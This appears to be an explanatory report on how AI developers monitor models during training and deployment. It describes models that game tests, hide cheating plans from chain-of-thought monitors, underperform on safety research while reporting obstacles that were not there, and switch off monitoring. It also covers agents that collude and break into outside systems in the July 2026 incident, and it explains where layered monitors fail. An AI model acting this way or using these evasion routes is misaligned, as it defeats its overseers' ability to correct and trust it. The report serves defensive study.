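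Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and that the text they generated stated they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 24% of the real ones.

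The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for an attack.

This makes a change in the score between two checkpoints hard to interpret. Suppose the model guesses the purpose correctly in 40% of attempts at one checkpoint and makes the opposite guess in the rest. At those success rates, the overall score is 38%. If the share of correct guesses rises to 60%, the score rises to 46%, even though the model responds to each guess as before. The test still had some value, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use. However, the test cases were only approximately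 matched to real ones, and six models are a small sample.

Counting a model's written remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests, as the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

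One remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers took past conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model continue them. For types of behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agents are harder to test this way because another model has to imitate the files and tools they use, and an inconsistency in its replies can reveal the simulation.

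OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Once researchers confirm such a failure, they can turn it into a fixed test for later models. An audit does not measure how common a failure is, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until the model fails.

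## What can be learned from the model's reasoning and actions during reinforcement learning?

Auditor agents provoke failures, but a reinforcement-learning run also produces millions of ordinary rollouts, each recording the model's reasoning and actions. Developers use a second model to check these rollouts.

### From rollouts to a curve

The second model, or monitor, is usually a language model with written instructions on what to look for, such as the agent cheating on a test or exceeding its permissions. Software gives the monitor the task, the agent's chain of thought, the tool calls with their results, and the outcome. The monitor returns a category and a severity score, and the software flags the rollout if the score is high enough.

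The reasoning helps because the same action can be harmless or harmful. An agent may open a settings file to fix a bug or to look for the answers to the tests, and it often writes down why in its reasoning.

Engineers plot the share of flagged rollouts against the training step to follow a behaviour through training. Suppose a step has 2,000 rollouts and the monitor flags 14 of them for probing the sandbox, a rate of 0.7%. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.2 percentage points, so a single step gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Averaging over 50 steps, or 100,000 rollouts, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 points.

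A change in the mix of tasks can also move the curve. If the monitor flags 4% of rollouts on security tasks and 0.5% on everything else, raising the share of security tasks from 5% to 20% lifts the overall rate from about 0.7% to 1.2%, even though the model behaves as before on each kind of task. Plotting separate curves for each kind of task and each kind of behaviour avoids this.

OpenAI uses its curves to investigate how training contributes to a behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

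### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

In 2025, OpenAI tested this kind of monitoring on an unreleased reasoning model while it was learning to program. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, prompted to look for reward hacking. The reasoning model had learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to make the testing software skip tests. Both cheats worked on many tasks.

The monitor caught 95% of these cheats when it had access to the agent's reasoning, while a monitor that had only the actions and output caught 60%. The agent often stated its plan outright, which is why a weaker model could catch the cheating.

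The researchers then reduced the agent's reward whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. This reduced cheating at first, but with more training the agent learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating. Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help* quotes the researchers' conclusion that such training "may even cause the model to obscure its true intentions".

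### Two rising curves at OpenAI

Internal Model 1 is OpenAI's name for the research model behind most of the July 2026 security incident. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and plotted the rates of two behaviours.

The first was probing the surrounding systems. Agents searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. Probing became more frequent during the run, and training reinforced it. Training can reinforce probing that earns no reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in successful attempts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original through a flaw in the testing interface and received a high reward. The agent had briefly considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed.

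The second was unauthorised communication between agents that were supposed to work alone. It often began when one agent left itself a note in an outside system and others found it. The agents could then share information there. These cases were rare, but the severe ones, such as passing data to other agents, became more common over the run. OpenAI believes the behaviour came from other tasks, in which it had trained agents to work together using tools meant for that purpose.

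OpenAI did the analysis afterwards, so it could apply the same monitor to early and late steps, and the rising curve cannot come from a change in the monitor. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's recall using what it learned from the incident. A live monitor without those improvements would probably have flagged fewer cases and might have missed the trend. Later versions of the model may also have written more about what they were doing, which would make the same behaviour easier to detect.

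OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during all reinforcement learning with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models.

### A falling curve at Google

In October 2026, Google reported that a model cheated more but discussed it less after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

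The penalty could do this even if the model has no intention of hiding anything. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and the only penalty is 0.5 for mentioning it in the reasoning. If one attempt takes the shortcut openly and another takes it silently, they earn 0.5 and 1. Training compares each reward with the average of 0.75, so it makes the open attempt less likely and the silent one more likely.

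If the solution features indicate the number of shortcuts reasonably well, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start are as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent shortcuts became about four times as common. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10% on this estimate, compared with a 61% fall in the terms. Both figures can be right, because the model may have used fewer of the terms per shortcut, or mentioned shortcuts less often in attempts where it did not take one. An engineer who monitored only the terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

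In a comparable Google run, the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although the evidence comes from one small run that Google had not designed as an experiment.

The general problem is that a flag rate mixes two things, how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If p is the share of bad rollouts, R the monitor's recall and A its false-alarm rate, the flag rate is

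F = pR + (1 − p)A.

Solving for p gives

p = (F − A) / (R − A).

If a monitor flags 1.7% of rollouts and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, then about 1.3% of rollouts are bad if its recall is 90%. If its recall has dropped to 40%, the same flag rate means that about 3.0% are bad. In Google's run, the recall of a monitor that caught only openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen from 89% to 64%. To interpret a falling flag rate, engineers therefore have to keep measuring the monitor's recall on cases where they already know the answer.

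Google uses its monitors' flags to find and fix weak training tasks. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Fixing a loophole removes the reward for cheating whether or not the model mentions the cheating.

OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its tests showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. So a brief or weak penalty on a model's reasoning may do little damage.

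Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought distorts developers' understanding of their current models, because misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can find mistakes or unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures it during training as well as before deployment.

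The main score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers. It multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = R × (1 − A).

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing, even though flagging nothing would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of cases were bad.

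*CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why this works better than the more common F1 score, which depends on how often the model misbehaves. For example, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate might review 10,000 rollouts from each of two models.

| | Model A: 10% bad | Model B: 1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rollouts flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless rollouts flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
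| Precision | 64% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| g-mean² | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The monitor is equally good at telling bad rollouts from harmless ones in both models, but F1 makes the better-behaved model look much harder to monitor. G-mean² leaves out the practical burden of false alarms, which make up six of every seven flags with model B. OpenAI has since added comparisons between matched pairs of cases and an estimate of the risk that remains after controls have acted.

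To measure recall, researchers need cases where they know what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* has three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solution methods, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
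- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to decide whether the model's work has some property, such as reward hacking.

Intervention tests are noisy because a model's answers vary between attempts, so an answer that changes after a hint may have changed by chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and a method for filtering out cases where noise dominates.

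In these tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Developers can sometimes get the same performance from a smaller model that reasons at length as from a larger one that reasons more briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation for the same result.

### Why reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

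In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers from many AI companies and institutes, warned that monitoring a model's reasoning was a fragile opportunity that might not last. By late 2026 there was evidence for this concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company could rely less and less on such monitoring.

OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time of its release in 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. This is partly because the models are more capable, but architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation also contributed.

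The argument for relying on written reasoning has been that when a difficult task takes more steps than a model can do internally, some of the relevant information has to appear in the text. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) points out that a reader may still not be able to understand that text. Models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human writing, and further training could weaken that habit. Google DeepMind therefore built an automated rater to measure how readable the reasoning is.

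A change in architecture can also let a model do more work without writing it down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but they may write down fewer of their steps.

Researchers also test whether a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by asking it to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Failure is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning would have trouble disguising it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Reinforcement learning had made models more than ten times worse at controlling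 their reasoning.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra was an exception, following such instructions 60.9% of the time in OpenAI's tests with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was checking its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading monitors in some tests.

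A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily intend to deceive. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's model of that name can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks.

These results make an encouraging finding about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra produced about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flag count alone doesn't show that Astra misbehaved less, because the two models would have misbehaved equally often if false alarms were negligible and the monitor's recall was half as high for Astra. There is no evidence that recall fell that far, and monitors can use a model's actions as well as its reasoning,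 so Astra may well have behaved better.

Seeing a model's reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check simulated security work by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor a reason for the drop in performance. Plausible written justifications may have led the monitor to excuse actions it would otherwise have flagged. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A simple precaution would be to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on both the actions and the reasoning, and investigate when they disagree.

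A model's written reasoning can be incomplete without being misleading. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. But Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. By other measures, more than half of some models' explanations that didn't mention the hint were faithful. A monitor that looks only for explicit mentions would miss evidence of the hint's influence in the other steps.

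### A problem that monitors had not flagged

OpenAI's researchers noticed in late 2026 that Astra was strangely unhelpful with their safety work. It added unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. One project was stuck for days until the team switched to another model. In most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to perform badly, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour.

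It is hard for a monitor to tell whether poor work is deliberate, because capable models also fail at difficult tasks for ordinary reasons. The researchers therefore made matched pairs of programming tasks, with one version presented as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. They scored the results against a list of requirements that Astra could not see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both versions.

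Since the tasks were otherwise alike, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The method also doesn't use the model's reasoning, so it would work on a model that didn't write any. But someone has to suspect in advance which difference between tasks matters. Comparing safety and capabilities research would not have revealed the problem if it had depended on, say, the programming language.

The team then looked for an explanation in Astra's reasoning. Most of the gap remained when they excluded open refusals and attempts where Astra wrote that it had decided to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every attempt in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap about 50% larger.

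Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that Astra underperformed as part of a strategy. He suggests that, rather than deliberately sabotaging these tasks, Astra may treat them as questionable without refusing them outright. Safety research often involves attacking a model's safeguards or training a model to evade a monitor, which can resemble the requests that developers train models to turn down. The link with ethical doubt and the effect of telling Astra to be careful both fit this explanation, but neither proves it, because attempts that express doubt may also differ in other ways.

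Williams adds that hidden underperformance can slow safety research whatever the cause. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Expressions of ethical doubt were more common, appearing in 7.9% of safety tasks and 2.9% of capabilities tasks. The explicit decisions are probably only part of the problem, since most of the gap in the matched tests came from attempts without one.

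## How do AI companies screen all of a model's actions without reviewing each in full?

Serious misbehaviour, such as breaking out of a sandbox, is probably much rarer than Astra's decisions to withhold help. To catch it, a company has to check nearly everything its models do. Storing the records is easier than reviewing them. If each of the 100 million rollouts in Reflection's campaign had 50,000 tokens, the text would take up about 20 TB, less than one day of Tencent's compact traces from 10,000 GPUs. To review it all, a language model would have to read five trillion tokens.

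Companies review in stages, running checks that need little compute on most of the traffic and more intensive ones on the few cases that look suspicious. The most detailed public example is the system OpenAI described on October 29, 2026. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders.

### OpenAI's four layers

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes for high recall because a case they miss usually gets no further review. Everything they flag goes to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the rest.

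Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. OpenAI gives this reviewer the same context the agent had when it acted, so the reviewer can check, for example, whether the user allowed a particular command. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

In frontier reinforcement learning and in employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent stops working and hands back control. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when the window fills up, the agent replaces older text with a summary, which can omit details.

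OpenAI did not run the reviewer at these summaries until it expanded the system. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that tested the older version, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic covered by the rules may have escaped review between May and July, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A long turn can still delay a review, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, NDTV Profit reports.

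If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the available transcripts from all of the monitored agent's context windows, and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. For example, if the reviewer flags an agent for opening a file of passwords, the investigator might find that the file was part of a security exercise and that the agent had permission to use it.

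OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for events that may need a quick response, such as an escape from a sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents. OpenAI uses it for sensitive workloads such as reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal Codex use. If an agent tries to contact an outside server and its transcript contains only an error message, the network log can show whether any data got out anyway. Engineers at Alibaba had to do this matching themselves, tracing firewall alerts back to the agent's tool calls.

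The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports from many cases to find recurring failures. For workloads that skip Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert responders directly.

These comparisons work only if the agent can't edit the records. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend keeping transcripts in storage where each file can be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

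### Do the probes run during frontier training?

OpenAI's accounts from August and October seem to conflict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a system that starts with activation classifiers run on every token the model generates. It requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning with tools in the company's stronger models. According to the October account, however, frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

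The August post may describe the general design without its exceptions, or OpenAI may have changed the design by October. "Every sampled token" also refers to how often the probes take a reading, not which workloads use them. The October account is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to current practice. So in frontier training, the reviewer checks the agents' work whether or not a probe would have flagged it.

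NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the probes' sensitivity but doesn't say whether they flag too much of this traffic or too little. Either would be a good reason to leave them out, since probes that flag most of the traffic save the reviewer hardly any work, and probes that miss too much leave serious cases unreviewed. Reinforcement learning also changes the model's activations, so probes fitted to an earlier checkpoint can become unreliable during the run.

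### Rare problems and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when problems are rare. Suppose 10 of a million rollouts are bad, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags

10 × 0.90 = 9 bad rollouts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

Fewer than one in 100 flags turns out to be a real problem. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking all the flags from a million rollouts would take 168 hours. Reflection's campaign produced a million rollouts about every seven hours, so keeping up would require about 24 people reviewing flags at all times.

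Adding a stage removes most of the false alarms. In the next example, the reviewer has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The investigator confirms 90% of the bad rollouts it examines and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The table gives the average result.

| | Bad rollouts | Harmless rollouts | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the reviewer | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
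| After the investigator | 8.55 | 100 | 8% |

A person now has about 109 cases to check instead of 10,000. In return, the system catches slightly fewer bad rollouts, because a case has to get past both stages:

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

A third stage with 90% recall would lower this to 77%.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the reviewer's and investigator's errors are independent, meaning the investigator would be equally likely to catch a case whether or not the reviewer caught it. In this example, the assumption has little effect on recall. Combined recall is 90% if the investigator would also miss every case the reviewer misses, and 85% if they never miss the same case.

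Related errors matter much more for false alarms. The harmless rollouts that reach the investigator have already misled the reviewer, and an investigator that sees only the same text might make the same mistake. If it wrongly confirmed half of them instead of 1%, people would have about 5,000 false alarms to check. This is a strong reason to give later stages different evidence, such as network logs or the results of running code.

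An agent that misbehaves for a long time gives the reviewer several chances to notice. If each review had a 50% chance of catching it and the errors were independent, five reviews would catch it 97% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since the same reviewer may accept the same excuse every time.

False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use its flags, and they are why the company doesn't page staff around the clock for every workload.

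### What the random 5% can find

Suppose the probes miss 20 bad rollouts. Each has a 5% chance of entering the random sample, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. If it flags 90% of the problematic actions it reviews, the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is about 60%.

A single missed rollout has only a 5% chance of entering the sample, so the sample offers little protection against one disastrous event. But it can reveal a recurring blind spot, because after 59 misses there is a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one of them.

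The sample of unflagged traffic can account for most of the reviewer's work. If the probes flag 1% of traffic, the reviewer receives that 1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%, or about 6% in total. A smaller sample would reduce that work but find fewer of the probes' blind spots.

Frontier training runs don't need this sample because they don't use the probes, but the reviewer can miss some kinds of actions too. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which could help find what the reviewer misses.

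### A filter that judges meaning

Chimbuko, the monitoring system for supercomputers, also runs a cheap test everywhere and leaves the costly analysis for a small number of cases.

But Chimbuko only has to check whether a duration is far from the average. OpenAI's reviewer has to interpret the action, because an unusual action may be harmless, and a common one may be a violation if the user has forbidden it.

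Error rates are harder to know when a language model reviews the actions. There is a mathematical limit on how many durations Chimbuko's six-sigma rule can flag, but no such limit on how often a language model misjudges an action, so OpenAI has to measure that on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, but part of the advantage came from instructions OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

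OpenAI does not give the detection rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the recall of the whole system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company's auditor agents, which try to provoke misbehaviour, also help test whether the safeguards would catch it. Outside researchers may provide more evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers, and Goodfire will work on monitoring training runs.

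A filter that reads text can also be misled by that text, unlike a monitor that measures GPU timing. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in which a monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when the monitor could not see the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could. The UK AI Security Institute saw the same effect with Astra, but it was much smaller.

Monitoring can also change the model if the results affect training. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, this taught models to hide their intentions. To avoid that, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the rollout in the training data when a rollout triggers a misalignment monitor.

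The September guidelines are consistent with this, even though they recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. The misalignment monitor can read the chain of thought but doesn't set the reward. That is the job of the grader, which, under the guidelines, has no access to the chain of thought. This separation should reduce the pressure on models to hide bad intentions. The drawback is that if a grader gives a high reward to a rollout that the monitor has flagged, training will still reinforce the behaviour until engineers correct the grader or the task.

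### Cost and coverage

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. Reflection used up to 8,576 GPUs to generate rollouts, so at that rate it would have needed about 1,700 more for monitoring. Hardware monitoring adds much less overhead. Tencent's tracing system, for example, adds less than 2% to a job's running time.

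Probes need so little computation that nearly all the expense must come from the language models that review and investigate.

The total depends on how much traffic reaches each stage:

C = c₀ + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂.

Here c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of probing, reviewing and investigating a rollout, as fractions of the computing power needed to generate it. The shares of rollouts that reach the reviewer and the investigator are f₁ and f₂. Suppose a review costs 0.15 and an investigation costs 5, and the probes cost almost nothing. If the reviewer reads everything and passes on 1%, the total is

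0.15 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.20, or 20%.

If probes sent only 6% of rollouts to the reviewer, the reviewer's share of the cost would fall from 15% to 0.9%. Skipping the probes in frontier training is therefore expensive, but a missed case there could also do more harm.

The monitoring runs asynchronously, so training can continue during a review. This avoids delays, but an agent may take further actions before the system has reviewed the earlier ones.

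OpenAI has made its monitoring rules much broader since July 2026. It had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and internal deployments, which it considered most dangerous, but the July incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where the misalignment monitors were not active. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools.

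By late October, the system covered every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools.

Gaps in coverage reduce the share of problems that the whole system can catch. If the reviewer and investigator together catch 85.5% of the bad rollouts they receive, but 10% of the traffic never reaches them, the system catches only about 77% overall. That calculation assumes the missing traffic is typical, and the share would be lower if an agent could choose what to leave out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in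 which an agent launched a workload with monitoring turned off, and that it plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic also uses AI models to monitor its agents, but it has published less about how it monitors training. Its August 2026 risk report describes a monitor that searches training data for reward hacking, and the company says it does not train its models against that monitor. A separate system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they check.

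Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where this system operates, but gives no percentage. It reviews only a random 0.2% of some traffic, and that traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems. Random sampling at this rate can detect frequent behavior but will miss most isolated incidents. If there are 20 bad cases, a 0.2% sample has about a 4% chance of including at least one, while a 5% sample has a 64% chance. There would have to be more than 500 bad cases for the 0.2% sample to reach 64%.

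In its October review of the risk report, METR also criticised the days-long lag in human review and the simple ways to turn off the monitoring. The risk report's figures end on July 15, so they don't show whether Anthropic has since expanded its coverage.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. It proposes measuring how much activity the monitors cover, how well they detect problems and how quickly the company responds. A prototype monitor reviewed about a million tasks by programming agents and became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, another of the company's agents. Most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. Diario TI points out that Google DeepMind has not specified which parts of the plan are in use.

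Google also uses monitor flags to repair weak training tasks. There appears to be no public figure for the share of rollouts it screens or the computing power the screening takes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reviewer and investigators in all frontier runs | Monitor searches training data for reward hacking | Monitor flags help engineers repair tasks |
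| Share of training rollouts screened | All, under the rules for frontier runs | No public figure | No public figure |
| Internal use | All deployments with tools | Review after the fact, with 0.2% samples of some traffic | Prototype reviewed about a million programming tasks |
| Monitoring cost | About 20% of the computing power monitored | No public figure | No public figure |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published systems in which probes pass suspicious cases to a language model. These systems resemble OpenAI's first two layers but are meant to stop users from misusing a model. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) compares the two. Anthropic's probes use activations from every layer of the model and check both prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer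 and check only prompts, for cyberattacks. Every method that Google DeepMind tested still missed known jailbreaks more than 1% of the time. Neither system addresses whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes.

There appears to be no public description of how Meta screens a model's actions during training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought. But METR was assessing the risks from agents that the companies already used internally, so Meta's participation doesn't show what it monitors during training.

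## What happens after an alarm, and who can stop a training run?

An alert from a monitor helps only if a person or a program then stops the agent. After an agent first crosses a boundary, it keeps running for a time

T = t_detect + t_decide + t_enforce.

The delay before a model stops has three parts: the time until an alert, the time until someone orders a stop, and the time until the model stops. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how each part can go wrong. In June, staff let an evaluation continue after an early alert, and they did not discover the July break-in that followed until days after it happened. In September, the alert came within minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

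### Warnings before the July breach

The July incident grew out of messages agents had been leaving for one another on OpenAI's package server since May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

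The alert on June 27 was a better chance to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the network scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff had many of the important facts two weeks before agents broke into another company, but they advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

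When the server failed on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders treated this as an ordinary security breach, so they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and started a rebuilt server. These steps would be sensible against an outside attacker, but the agents came from OpenAI's own evaluations, which restarted on July 7 with some tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

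OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was at risk.

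### Five and a half hours on July 19

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security tool raised the alert that led to the discovery. The alert concerned unusual requests linked to the package server, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluations 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

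On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which connected the two investigations.

Responders had to undo what the agents had set up as well as stop them. They removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and ended six programs that agents had started. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint.

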